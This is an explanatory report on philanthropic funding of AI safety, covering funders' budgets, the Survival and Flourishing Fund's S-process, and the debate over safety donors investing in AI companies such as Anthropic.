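# Smaller and Newer Philanthropic Funders of AI Safety

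## Who funds AI safety besides the largest donor

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. AI companies employ safety researchers and governments run a few institutes, but much of the independent work, including research, policy work and training courses, depends on donations from foundations and wealthy people.

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through Good Ventures, the foundation they started in 2011. Coefficient Giving began as a project inside the charity evaluator GiveWell and later became independent. By November 2025, it had helped the couple give more than $4 billion to causes including AI, malaria, housing and farm animals, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

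AI has recently become a much larger part of that giving. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August of that year. As recently as March, Alexander Berger had thought AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

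Around Coefficient there are a dozen or so smaller funders, several of which opened in 2026.

### What the money pays for

Coefficient Giving's AI teams cover technical research, governance and policy, capacity building, and special projects for the possibility that very powerful AI arrives within a few years. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives examples. Percy Liang at Stanford used a grant to create Cybench, which evaluators now run on new models to measure how much they would help in a cyberattack. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, designs safeguards meant to hold even when a model tries to get round them. The think tanks RAND and the Center for New American Security study how to protect models from theft and how to build controls into computer chips. MATS, a training programme, pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers.

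A company that builds a more capable AI system gets the rewards quickly, while the risks are uncertain and distant, and fall mostly on other people. Competing firms therefore tend to spend too little on safety, which is why Coefficient Giving regards the field as a classic case for philanthropy.

Other funders define AI safety differently, so money given "for AI safety" can support quite different work. Manifund, a website where projects ask for money in public, keeps a running survey of what each funder supports, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, version of 1 November). Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, includes the welfare of AI systems. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, includes the effects of AI on young people. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants legal speed limits and off-switches for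 AI.

### One grant from application to report

A philanthropic grant is money given for a stated purpose. The recipient does the work and normally reports on it, but does not repay the money or give the funder shares.

In 2023 a few researchers posted a public application on Manifund to start Timaeus, a group that would study how structure forms inside a neural network during training. They described their earlier work and the mathematics behind the plan, and predicted concrete new techniques for AI alignment (getting systems to pursue the goals people intend) within two years. They wrote, "This agenda and its impact would not exist without us." The form also included a question about how the project could be actively harmful, which was reasonable because the research might help people build stronger systems as well as safer ones.

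Manifund's regrantors, individuals who each receive a budget to grant on their own judgement, did the vetting and made the decision without needing a committee's agreement. Four of them contributed a total of $143,000 in August 2023, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). At Coefficient Giving, a staff member investigates the proposal, and a typical grant now needs active approval from one other person. This process can also be quick. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

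Manifund handles payment, so a donor who wants to back a regrantor does not need to set up a foundation. It asks donors to add 5% for its running costs.

Timaeus' reporting was less orderly. After four months, it published early results and concluded that enough of a network's important structure forms in distinct stages to make its approach viable. In a later application, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus cited the 2023 work as validation and asked for money to extend its reserves from six months to about a year. Timaeus had asked for $670,000 for another Manifund project. Hoogland (2026), Timaeus' former director, filed that project's final report in August 2026, more than a year after the funded work had stopped, and apologized for the delay.

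Timaeus has since merged with Resolution, an alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Resolution was awarded $160 million in 2026, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far. Manifund treats its regrantors' $143,000 as an investment and calculates that the stake would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million its whole regranting programme has cost. The figure measures what a later funder was willing to pay, which is some evidence of quality but little evidence of whether the risk from AI has fallen. Manifund also chose the case with hindsight, from a list of its best grants.

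### Terms that funders use

*Marginal value* is the good that the next dollar does. Suppose a small research group asks for $500,000. The first $300,000 pays salaries the group needs to survive, another $100,000 buys computing time, and the last $100,000 pays for a nicer office. The grant as a whole may be excellent even though its last dollar does almost nothing. A funder with a fixed budget therefore tries to shift money between projects until the last dollar does about as much good in each. Coefficient Giving has historically worked this way, but Berger sees a limit to the approach. Many of Coefficient's best grants were far better than its marginal ones, but they existed only because staff had first recruited a founder, so comparing existing applications would never have found them.

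The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the grant. If Coefficient Giving would have paid for a project anyway, another donor's $100,000 mainly frees $100,000 of Coefficient's money for something else. But some grantees want less than half of their income to come from a single source, and Coefficient notes that a dollar from someone else can then allow them to accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures. Nobody can observe a counterfactual directly. Manifund describes the 2023 grant as the money that got Timaeus started, but another funder might have stepped in a month later.

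A *theory of impact* is a funder's account of how its grants are supposed to lower risk. For grants to Timaeus, the theory is roughly that researchers learn how abilities form during training, they use that knowledge to build better tests, and developers catch dangerous behaviour before they release a model. If any step fails, good research may change nothing. A theory can also cover a whole set of grants. EA Funds, which runs the new Transformative AI Fund, expects most of its early-stage grants to achieve little or nothing, and relies on an occasional great success to make up for the rest.

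A *fiscal sponsor* is a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project without charitable status, usually keeping a small percentage. Researchers without a legal entity often need one because they cannot easily accept a foundation grant themselves. Manifund offers this service to employees of AI companies who want to give away their own money. The employees choose the projects, and Manifund does the paperwork.

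US law also separates charities from advocacy groups. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can offer donors a tax deduction, but it may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose candidates for office. A social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and take some part in elections, as long as campaigning is not its main activity, but its donors generally get no charitable deduction. A think tank that publishes a study on how to audit AI models fits the first category, while a group that spends most of its budget pressing senators to pass an auditing bill belongs in the second. Private foundations may not earmark grants for lobbying, so such a group depends largely on individuals willing to give without a deduction.

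### The funders and their budgets

The table gives the figures Manifund published on 1 November 2026. Staff numbers are full-time equivalents for AI safety work only. The last column shows whether a funder accepts general applications from people it does not already know.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Staff | Open to strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker for Moskovitz, Tuna and other donors | $409M | $1B | 75 | No, but some open calls |
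| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | 3 | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors, with funds of its own | $60M | $200M | 18 | No |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that gives and invests | $30M | $100M | 11 | No |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled money for work in Europe and Asia | Not given | $100M | 12 | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M | 10 | Yes |
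| Lightcone Commons | New grant rounds for several funders | $0 | $45M | 2 | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | About $15M | $40M | 1 | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | 2 | No |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that makes quick grants | $0 | $11M | 1 | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Berlin fund of the investor Jan Beckers | Not given | About $10M | 2 | Yes |
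| Manifund | Platform for public proposals and regranting | $6M | $8M | 2 | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M | 1 | Yes |

The six funders that accept general applications together expect to give about $142 million in 2026, well under what the OpenAI Foundation alone may give. Most of the money goes to projects that a funder's staff sought out, or to people who answered a call for proposals on a specific topic.

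Many of the entries are estimates. Longview's $200 million was a target in recruitment material that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for everything it supports, including animal welfare. Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years, and the $10 million listed is a guess at one year's share. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund publishes no annual figures. Manifund's table lists the fund as giving $40 million in 2026, based on private communications, while Manifund's grants database, Trace, lists $25 million. Manifund describes Trace's totals for funders that do not report as best guesses.

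The figures also mix grants that have been recommended, committed and paid, stages that can be far apart in time. By late September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes, not only AI, and had paid out nearly $200 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $64 million is its estimate of the grants that will result from recommendations in its main 2026 round, and it has already lowered that estimate once. Coefficient Giving counts commitments, some of which run for years, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

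Coefficient's $1 billion figure is also ambiguous, because its staff have used it in two senses. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) spoke of around $1 billion for AI safety and catastrophic biological risk together, and Manifund's profile also lists the sum under "catastrophic risks". That same month, Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance grants at Coefficient, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that he expected about $1 billion from Good Ventures for AI alone. The September announcement supports his version, since it lists biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million for the year to date. The 2025 entry is less certain. Coefficient reports $351 million, but Manifund reached $409 million by adding up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general.

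The table counts some money more than once. In 2025, Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Manifund thinks this double counting barely changes the overall picture, which is fair for the large totals, but it matters more for the small ones at the bottom of the table. In the first ten months of 2026, about $7 million passed through Manifund, including $2.77 million in grants from the Tactical Opportunities Fund.

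The list is not complete either. It leaves out Founders Pledge, whose *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports just over $1 million in grants from a network of entrepreneurs who give, and the Future of Life Institute, which made $7.08 million in grants in 2025. It also omits gifts in kind. In October 2026, for example, the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing time worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

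### Different judgement or more of the same

Coefficient Giving has asked for more funders. Good Ventures turns down some grants that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding, and Coefficient cites conservative AI policy groups as an example. A group that lobbies in Brussels also benefits from having visibly European donors. Coefficient admits that it was slow to see how far advances in AI had raised the value of technical safety research, and says it is glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund was already funding some of it. It believes it can usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI grant, but that estimate comes from an appeal to donors, without a supporting calculation.

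It is harder to tell how independent the other funders are. Moskovitz is paying $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, although people outside Coefficient chose those grants. Coefficient also now advises dozens of other philanthropists, whose grants may largely reflect its judgement.

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post, who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was puzzled that its part-time evaluators direct millions of dollars after studying the field for a month or two. He reasoned that if this is easy, Coefficient should be able to do it too and good organisations should not be short of money, but if it is hard, the fund may be doing harm. Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may still need funding because it wants other donors, because further grants to it would fall below Coefficient's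 bar, or because his staff have not had time to look. He also had information that made him doubt some of the fund's grantees, and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made the same choices.

Their exchange leaves open whether the smaller funders mainly pay for more of what Coefficient already funds, or whether they find good work that Coefficient misses or cannot support and fund it with money that would still be there if Moskovitz and Tuna changed their minds.

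## Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn: donors who also financed AI companies

Technology entrepreneurs paid for much of the early work on AI safety, years before Moskovitz and Tuna gave anything to it. The best known included PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped write the software behind Skype. All three also put money into companies that were trying to build powerful AI. Of the three, only Tallinn still appears among the funders that Manifund tracks.

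### Thiel and the Singularity Institute

In 2006, Thiel started giving to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, had co-founded in 2000. It became one of the first organisations to study how to prevent a machine more intelligent than people from harming them, and in 2013 it changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI lists Thiel's foundation among its largest donors, with about $1.6 million in total.

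Thiel also supported the safety institute's conference, the Singularity Summit. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg went there in 2010 to look for money to start DeepMind, now one of the leading AI laboratories. Thiel's venture firm became one of its first investors.

Thiel has since turned against the people he used to fund. In private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he named Yudkowsky as an example of someone who wants to stop science and compared such people to the Antichrist, according to leaked recordings reviewed by the Washington Post. His own philanthropy has a different purpose, and Fortune (2026) reports that the Thiel Fellowship, which he has run since 2011, gives young people $200,000 to skip college and build something. MIRI survived the loss of his support because other donors had taken his place.

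### Musk's $10 million and the OpenAI pledges

In January 2015 Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded the nonprofit the year before. Almost 300 teams applied for grants, and in July FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 of them. Open Philanthropy provided $1.2 million of the programme's budget. The grants ranged from about $20,000 to $1.5 million, and the largest went to a centre for AI policy research at Oxford and Cambridge under the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

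Several teams, including Stuart Russell's at Berkeley, studied how a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon worked on systems that can explain their decisions. Other grants paid for research on the economic effects of AI, on human control over autonomous weapons, and on MIRI's theoretical questions about superintelligent systems. Few computer science departments had worked on these subjects before, and the programme gave established academics a reason to start. A smaller round in 2018 gave about $2 million to ten more teams.

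Musk's next commitment was much larger on paper. When OpenAI started as a nonprofit in December 2015, it announced that Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and several other donors had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Emails that OpenAI published in 2024 show that Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise about $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever the others did not provide.

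The donors gave far less than the $1 billion announced. In his February 2024 complaint against OpenAI, Musk put his own contributions at more than $44 million between 2016 and September 2020. In a January 2026 filing, his side gave a figure of about $38 million. OpenAI says it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, or roughly $135 million in total, which is under 14% of the announced sum. The gap is partly due to how the founders arrived at the number, since nobody had expected to spend $1 billion soon. But Musk also left the board in 2018 after a dispute about control, and his promise to make up the difference was worth little after that. In 2019, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft put in $1 billion.

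### Tallinn's fortune

Tallinn was a founding engineer of the file-sharing program Kazaa and later of Skype, which eBay bought in 2005. In an interview at EA Global 2018, an effective altruism conference, the host said Tallinn had become involved with AI and other existential risks about eight years earlier. Besides FLI, he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

Although Tallinn is Estonian, much of his money goes to the United States. Tallinn (2025) explains in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that there are more options there, and that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, apart from a few people in Oxford.

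Cryptocurrency later became an important part of the wealth Tallinn could give away. Fortune (2020) reports two early gifts to Faculty AI, a London company that builds machine-learning systems for businesses and governments. He gave it 350 units of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in January 2018, then worth about $434,000, and 50 bitcoins in March 2020, worth about $316,000. The money was for work on present-day problems such as biased algorithms and data privacy. Tallinn had already been a seed investor in Faculty.

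Tallinn has also invested in larger AI companies. According to *Jaan Tallinn*, a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI, he was an investor director of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. In May 2021 he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, the first large one for the company, which former OpenAI employees had just started. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic, also took part. Several of today's safety funders were therefore among Anthropic's first shareholders.

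Tallinn has said that he takes only small stakes in AI companies because he tries not to accelerate them. That is hard to reconcile with his leading a funding round for Anthropic, because a lead investor normally negotiates the round's terms and puts in one of the largest amounts.

### A pledge priced in ether

Tallinn (2020), in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, made a public commitment for the years 2020 to 2024. Each year he would give at least 20,000 times the lowest price of ether in that year. In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, so he owed:

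20,000 × $2,100 = $42 million

Tallinn reported $51 million in "endpoint grants", which go to the organisations doing the work rather than to other grantmakers. A further $2 million went on administration and software for philanthropy. His grants exceeded the minimum by $9 million, or 21%.

| Year | Lowest ether price | Minimum promised | Grants he reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Not given | About $2.1M | $4.3M |
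| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4M | $22M |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9M | $23M |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8M | $44M |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42M | $51M |

Tallinn's promised minimum for 2020 is an estimate, because *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* (2021) says only that he gave about twice what he had promised. He came proportionally closest to the minimum in 2022, when the $23 million reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* (2023) was about 16% above it. Over the five years, he promised about $102 million and reported giving about $144 million.

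This is a cautious pledge for someone who owns a lot of ether, because selling 20,000 ether at any time in the year would raise at least enough to meet it. The amount also rises and falls with the donor's wealth. Tallinn's minimum grew about twentyfold between 2020 and 2024 under the same formula.

Tallinn's formula is much less demanding in a year when the price of ether rises. Ether was cheapest at the start of 2021, which set his minimum for the year at $14.4 million. That autumn it traded above $4,000, making 20,000 ether worth over $80 million. He expected to have more to give than his usual channel could absorb. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (2022), he mentioned a substantial charitable project that he had not yet counted and thought it likely that he would report it later if the ether price held.

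Tallinn reported these totals himself, and they include some money that is hard to classify. The 2021 figure contains $1.9 million for organisations that make their own grants, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, and he accepted that some of this probably should not have been counted. Excluding all of it leaves $20.1 million. Some of the money also went to causes other than AI safety. He has supported research on extending human life, although he considers it less important than what he calls "civilisation's life extension". doc.surf's *Jaan Tallinn*, an encyclopedia-style biography, also lists $482,000 for a foundation that wants people to have more children.

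Tallinn kept giving after the pledge ended. He made more than $4 million in endpoint grants in the first quarter of 2025 and pledged at least $10 million to that year's Survival and Flourishing Fund round. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists recommended grants totaling $34.3 million, all from Tallinn, although some may never become final. His share of the main 2026 round is $34.1 million, according to Manifund. He has also offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons if other funders match it.

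### What Tallinn wants to pay for

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives Tallinn's written priorities to the people who evaluate applications through its S-process. According to Manifund's summary, some of these priorities are restrictive and others are constructive.

The restrictions are data-centre certification, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, veto committees and off-switches. Broadly, certification would require operators of large computing sites to prove that they meet safety rules, and speed limits would cap how fast AI may advance or run. Liability laws would make developers pay for the harm their systems cause. Veto committees could stop risky experiments before they start, and off-switches would allow a shutdown if something went wrong.

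Tallinn also wants to set examples of good uses of AI. He lists AI that assists human intelligence, healthcare technology, "positive moralities", safety specifications for AI systems, and controls built into hardware. The last two could also help enforce the restrictions, since a regulator imposing a speed limit needs some way to check what the chips are doing.

In *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2024) told a commenter that the top priority should be to slow down "the extinction race" quickly, because success would leave time for more deliberate projects. He added that projects he could confidently call beneficial were surprisingly rare. Many efforts to improve the distant future work through several steps, any of which might have harmful side effects.

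A critic of Anthropic's early investors thought the proposed restrictions were far too weak. In the online discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, he told Tallinn that labels would inform the public without putting pressure on companies, and that a veto committee would give a false sense of security. He thought the supposedly independent boards at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had failed because other people could influence, restructure or ignore them. He called certification, speed limits and off-switches complicated schemes that companies could accept at first and later undermine. He had liked the liability proposal, but thought lobbying had since made such laws harder to pass. He argued that Tallinn would do better to fund local coalitions that oppose new data centres, since residents, environmental groups and experienced organisers were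 already working together on this.

Tallinn thanked the critic and replied that the list was more than a year old and badly needed an update, which other people were drafting. The summary Manifund published in November 2026 still contains all six restrictions the critic attacked. The critic was probably right that voluntary arrangements are weak. But blocking one data centre may only move it elsewhere, whereas a law on certification would apply to every site in a country.

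Tallinn has no plan to spend down his fortune before powerful AI arrives. When asked about this in 2025, he said he was very uncertain about the timing, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it would not be obvious what to spend it on.

### Should a safety donor own shares in an AI company?

In the same discussion, Tallinn described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He thinks Moskovitz and FLI have followed similar policies, and says he is open to improving his own. But any improvement has to take into account that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, that he gives more when he is richer, and that his gifts are needed more if AI advances quickly.

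The last two points amount to a form of insurance, which some philanthropists call mission hedging. Suppose that a donor with $1 million considers slow and fast AI progress equally likely, and that a dollar given to safety does three times as much good if progress is fast. An ordinary fund would grow to $1.5 million in either case. AI shares would stay at $1 million if progress is slow and reach $2 million if it is fast, so they have the same average return. If a million dollars does one unit of good in the slow future and three in the fast one, the expected good is:

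Ordinary fund: ½ × 1.5 × 1 + ½ × 1.5 × 3 = 3.0

AI shares: ½ × 1 × 1 + ½ × 2 × 3 = 3.5

The shares do better because they pay out most when the money is most useful. But the calculation assumes the donor can sell them in time. If progress is so fast that the shares are still locked up when the money is needed, the second term disappears and the expected good falls to 0.5. Tallinn himself calls illiquidity a big constraint on his philanthropy and says his policy "does not work too well" if very little time remains.

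The example also assumes that buying the shares does not change the odds. If an investment makes fast progress more likely, the donor would have to subtract the resulting harm, so a great deal depends on whether Anthropic needed the money. The critic suspected that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting without Tallinn and Moskovitz, and would have preferred people worried about AI to refuse together to help start another such company. Tallinn was certain that the founders could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation, as several other groups that left OpenAI had done. The critic then largely conceded that venture capitalists would probably have supplied a few hundred million dollars. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought $500 million of Anthropic shares about a year after Tallinn's round, which fits that view. But nobody can check what would have happened in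 2021, before ChatGPT had made AI companies fashionable. Tallinn said that "sign uncertainty sucks" and agreed that he did not know whether the safety work he funded has made up for the extra competition.

Some people hope that an investor who cares about safety can also influence a laboratory from within. Tallinn claims little such influence. He believes that Anthropic's founders did not want venture capitalists' interest in profit to shape their early strategy, and he thinks it plausible but unclear that having "aligned" investors helped them recruit. The critic, however, conceded that the safety community would have lost influence over Anthropic's work if it had shunned the company.

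There is little evidence that early investors kept any real control, and they usually did not get their way on the decisions that became public. Musk said in 2014 that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, not to earn a return. According to Walter Isaacson's biography, he tried to prevent DeepMind's sale to Google by arranging a rival bid, but failed. He was also a co-founder of OpenAI and a major donor to it, but lost the argument about control. FTX's $500 million bought non-voting shares. In March 2023 Tallinn signed FLI's open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but Anthropic continued to develop new models. Investors may still have had influence through private advice that outsiders cannot see.

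Tallinn's best defence against the charge of speeding up AI is that founders could easily replace him as an investor, so his money accelerates them very little. But this also weakens the case that investing gives him influence, because founders have little reason to listen to an investor they can easily replace. An investor whose money a company badly needed would have more influence, but also more responsibility for what the company built.

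Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn replied that he had also hesitated because of the signal, and had discussed it at the time with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. But it is not obvious to him that the world would be better if he had refused, though he allows that the difference may still appear.

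Tallinn accepts as fair the criticism that if every safety-minded investor refused to buy AI shares, the effect could be larger than that of one refusal. He is willing to judge his decision as a policy that similar people might share, and links this to functional decision theory, which asks people to choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. Dai, whose refusal had prompted the remark, did not want that defence. He thinks people's motives and beliefs differ so much that hardly anyone's choice is tied to another's. Without such a link, investors would have to agree to refuse together, as the critic had proposed.

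The worry about bias is easier to test, at least in part. Tallinn's investments have not kept him from asking for rules that could cost him money. Shares in Anthropic would presumably lose value if governments imposed the speed limits he wants to fund. In October 2025 he also signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The critic had a narrower concern, that a shareholder would find it socially harder to criticise a particular company. He asked Tallinn to publish any doubts about a start-up before investing in it. Tallinn answered that he could not recall having such doubts about a company outside AI, but he did not say whether he would publish his doubts about AI companies.

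Coefficient Giving handles the conflict of interest differently. According to Manifund, Coefficient said in October 2026 that by default neither it nor Good Ventures would keep a stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. In doing so, they give up the insurance that Tallinn values, because if the shares rise sharply, the gains will fund malaria prevention rather than AI safety.

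## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the S-process

Since 2019 Tallinn has made many of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds and recommends how to divide the money. For each round, SFF recruits six to twelve evaluators, called Recommenders, who return to their other work when the round ends. It has no permanent team of grantmakers. A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), develops the software for the rounds and helps to run them.

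The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-process, short for "simulation process". The method suits a donor who wants advice from several people, trusts some of them more than others, and does not need them to agree.

### From curves to grants

A Recommender who studies an application draws a curve of the marginal value of funding it, from the first dollar to the point where more money would be useless. Recommenders do not propose a grant size. They read each other's notes, argue in meetings and redraw their curves until the last meeting of the round.

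Tallinn draws similar curves for the Recommenders. His curve for one of them might start high, because he wants her best ideas funded, and then drop quickly, because he doubts the rest of her list. The software uses his curves to divide the budget among the Recommenders, then allocates each Recommender's share to the applicants she values most. If someone redraws a curve or the budget grows, the software recalculates all the grants, so Tallinn can compare many divisions before he settles on one. He can adjust the amounts at the end and make grants that the process did not recommend.

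Suppose a funder has $200,000 and trusts two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally, so each directs $100,000. Three applicants ask for $100,000 each. The table shows how much good Ana and Ben expect from each dollar in the first $50,000 of a grant and in the next $50,000.

| Applicant | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory group | 10, then 8 | 1, then 0 | 5.5, then 4 |
| Chip laboratory | 1, then 0 | 9, then 4 | 5, then 2 |
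| Training course | 6, then 5 | 6, then 5 | 6, then 5 |

Ana gives all $100,000 to the theory group because 10 and 8 are the highest numbers on her list. Ben gives $50,000 to the chip laboratory and $50,000 to the training course. The theory group therefore gets twice as much as the course, although Ben considers the group almost worthless and both of them think the course is decent.

A committee that ranked projects by their average score would do the opposite, giving the course $100,000 and the other two applicants $50,000 each. If the funder then allocated another $50,000 on Ana's advice, that money would also go to the course, because Ben has already paid for the first half and the second half is the best option left on her list.

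The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) designed the S-process to generally favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited about, so the grants do not represent the group's average opinion (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). Recommenders who object to a grant can publicly disown it. The 2024 list shows two such objections to a $119,000 grant to the Charter Cities Institute, but the grant remained on the list.

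In its 2025 round, SFF recommended $1.607 million for MIRI. The six Recommenders on its main panel, the Main Track, accounted for only $46,000 of this, and the three on a smaller panel, the Freedom Track, accounted for the other $1.561 million. SFF does not publish figures for individual Recommenders, so the Freedom Track's support could have come from one of them or from all three. The contrast with the Main Track may be misleading, because Nate Soares of MIRI was one of its six Recommenders, and an evaluator would normally stay out of a decision about his own organisation.

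SFF also has a partial remedy for projects like the training course. It averages everyone's curves, weighting each person equally, and treats the result as one more, simulated adviser called the Synthetic Mean Recommender. This average accounted for $3.58 million in 2025, about a tenth of the total. None of that money went to MIRI, but $676,000 went toward the $919,000 that SFF recommended for FAR AI, a safety research group that got modest sums from all three panels.

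### The three tracks

SFF added the Freedom Track and a third panel, the Fairness Track, in 2024. The Freedom Track looks for ways to stop governments, companies or others from using AI to concentrate authority, and the Fairness Track for ways to keep AI from benefiting only a privileged few. According to SFF's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* (2026), each value tends to be championed by left-leaning or right-leaning politicians, so a panel that seeks bipartisan consensus may neglect both. SFF therefore wants each value to have evaluators who hold it strongly.

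Applicants can flag a project for the Freedom Track, the Fairness Track, or both, but Recommenders on all three panels may fund any eligible project. In 2025 they often funded projects outside their own track. Projects flagged for freedom, alone or with fairness, received $11.82 million from all the panels combined. The Freedom Track's Recommenders directed $13.99 million, so at least $2.17 million of that must have gone to projects not flagged for freedom.

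The $13.99 million was also far above SFF's estimate of $2 million to $4 million for that track. Funding can exceed such an estimate because Tallinn's curves determine how much each Recommender directs, and he settles them only at the end. Freedom Track Recommenders directed an average of $4.7 million each that year, compared with $2.5 million on the Main Track and $0.6 million on the Fairness Track. Tallinn's trust in particular people thus affected the amounts much more than the budgets SFF had announced for their panels.

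### Speculation grants and matching pledges

A full round takes six to eight months, which is too long for a project about to run out of money. SFF therefore lets a standing group of 30 to 40 people, the Speculators, approve quick grants throughout the year. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the Speculators. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval.

A speculation grant also guarantees the applicant a place in a round. More than 95% of the applications that Recommenders evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant, so in practice the Speculators decide which applications are considered. A Recommender can add an application without a grant, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund says this is rare.

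SFF treats a speculation grant as an advance on the later grant from the main round. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had already received $120,000 when the 2025 round recommended $548,000, so $428,000 remained to be paid. The Center for AI Safety received a speculation grant of $433,911, but the Recommenders later recommended only $289,000. In such cases the applicant keeps the larger amount. These overpayments totaled $0.59 million in 2025, a small cost for faster grants in a round of $34.33 million.

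SFF also introduced the matching pledge in 2025. Tallinn promises to match what other donors give a project, at an agreed rate and up to a limit. To receive all of a $300,000 pledge, a charity has to raise $100,000 elsewhere if Tallinn gives three dollars for each outside dollar, $300,000 if he gives one dollar, and $600,000 if he gives 50 cents. SFF hopes this will bring in new donors and make its grantees less dependent on SFF.

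Pledges made up $9.71 million, or 28%, of the recommendations in 2025. They accounted for $1.392 million of the $1.607 million recommended for MIRI. The remaining $215,000 was a speculation grant that MIRI had already won, so all the new money the round offered MIRI was conditional.

Applicants who accepted a pledge instead of an ordinary grant got a better evaluation, because the software counted the good that the outside donations would do. This is reasonable if the pledge persuades people to give. But if a charity's regular supporters would have given the same amount anyway, the pledge has attracted no additional money and the project has gained an undeserved advantage over its competitors.

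### Results since 2019

SFF has grown from about $2 million in its first round to more than $60 million in the main round of 2026. The table totals each year's rounds, using the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* (2025) through 2024 and separate announcements after that.

| Year | Estimate before the rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1M–$2M | $2.0M |
| 2020 | $3.3M–$4.5M | $5.4M |
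| 2021 | $17M–$22M | $19.4M |
| 2022 | $13M–$18M | $18.1M |
| 2023 | $19M–$31M | $42.3M |
| 2024 | $6M–$19M | $24.0M |
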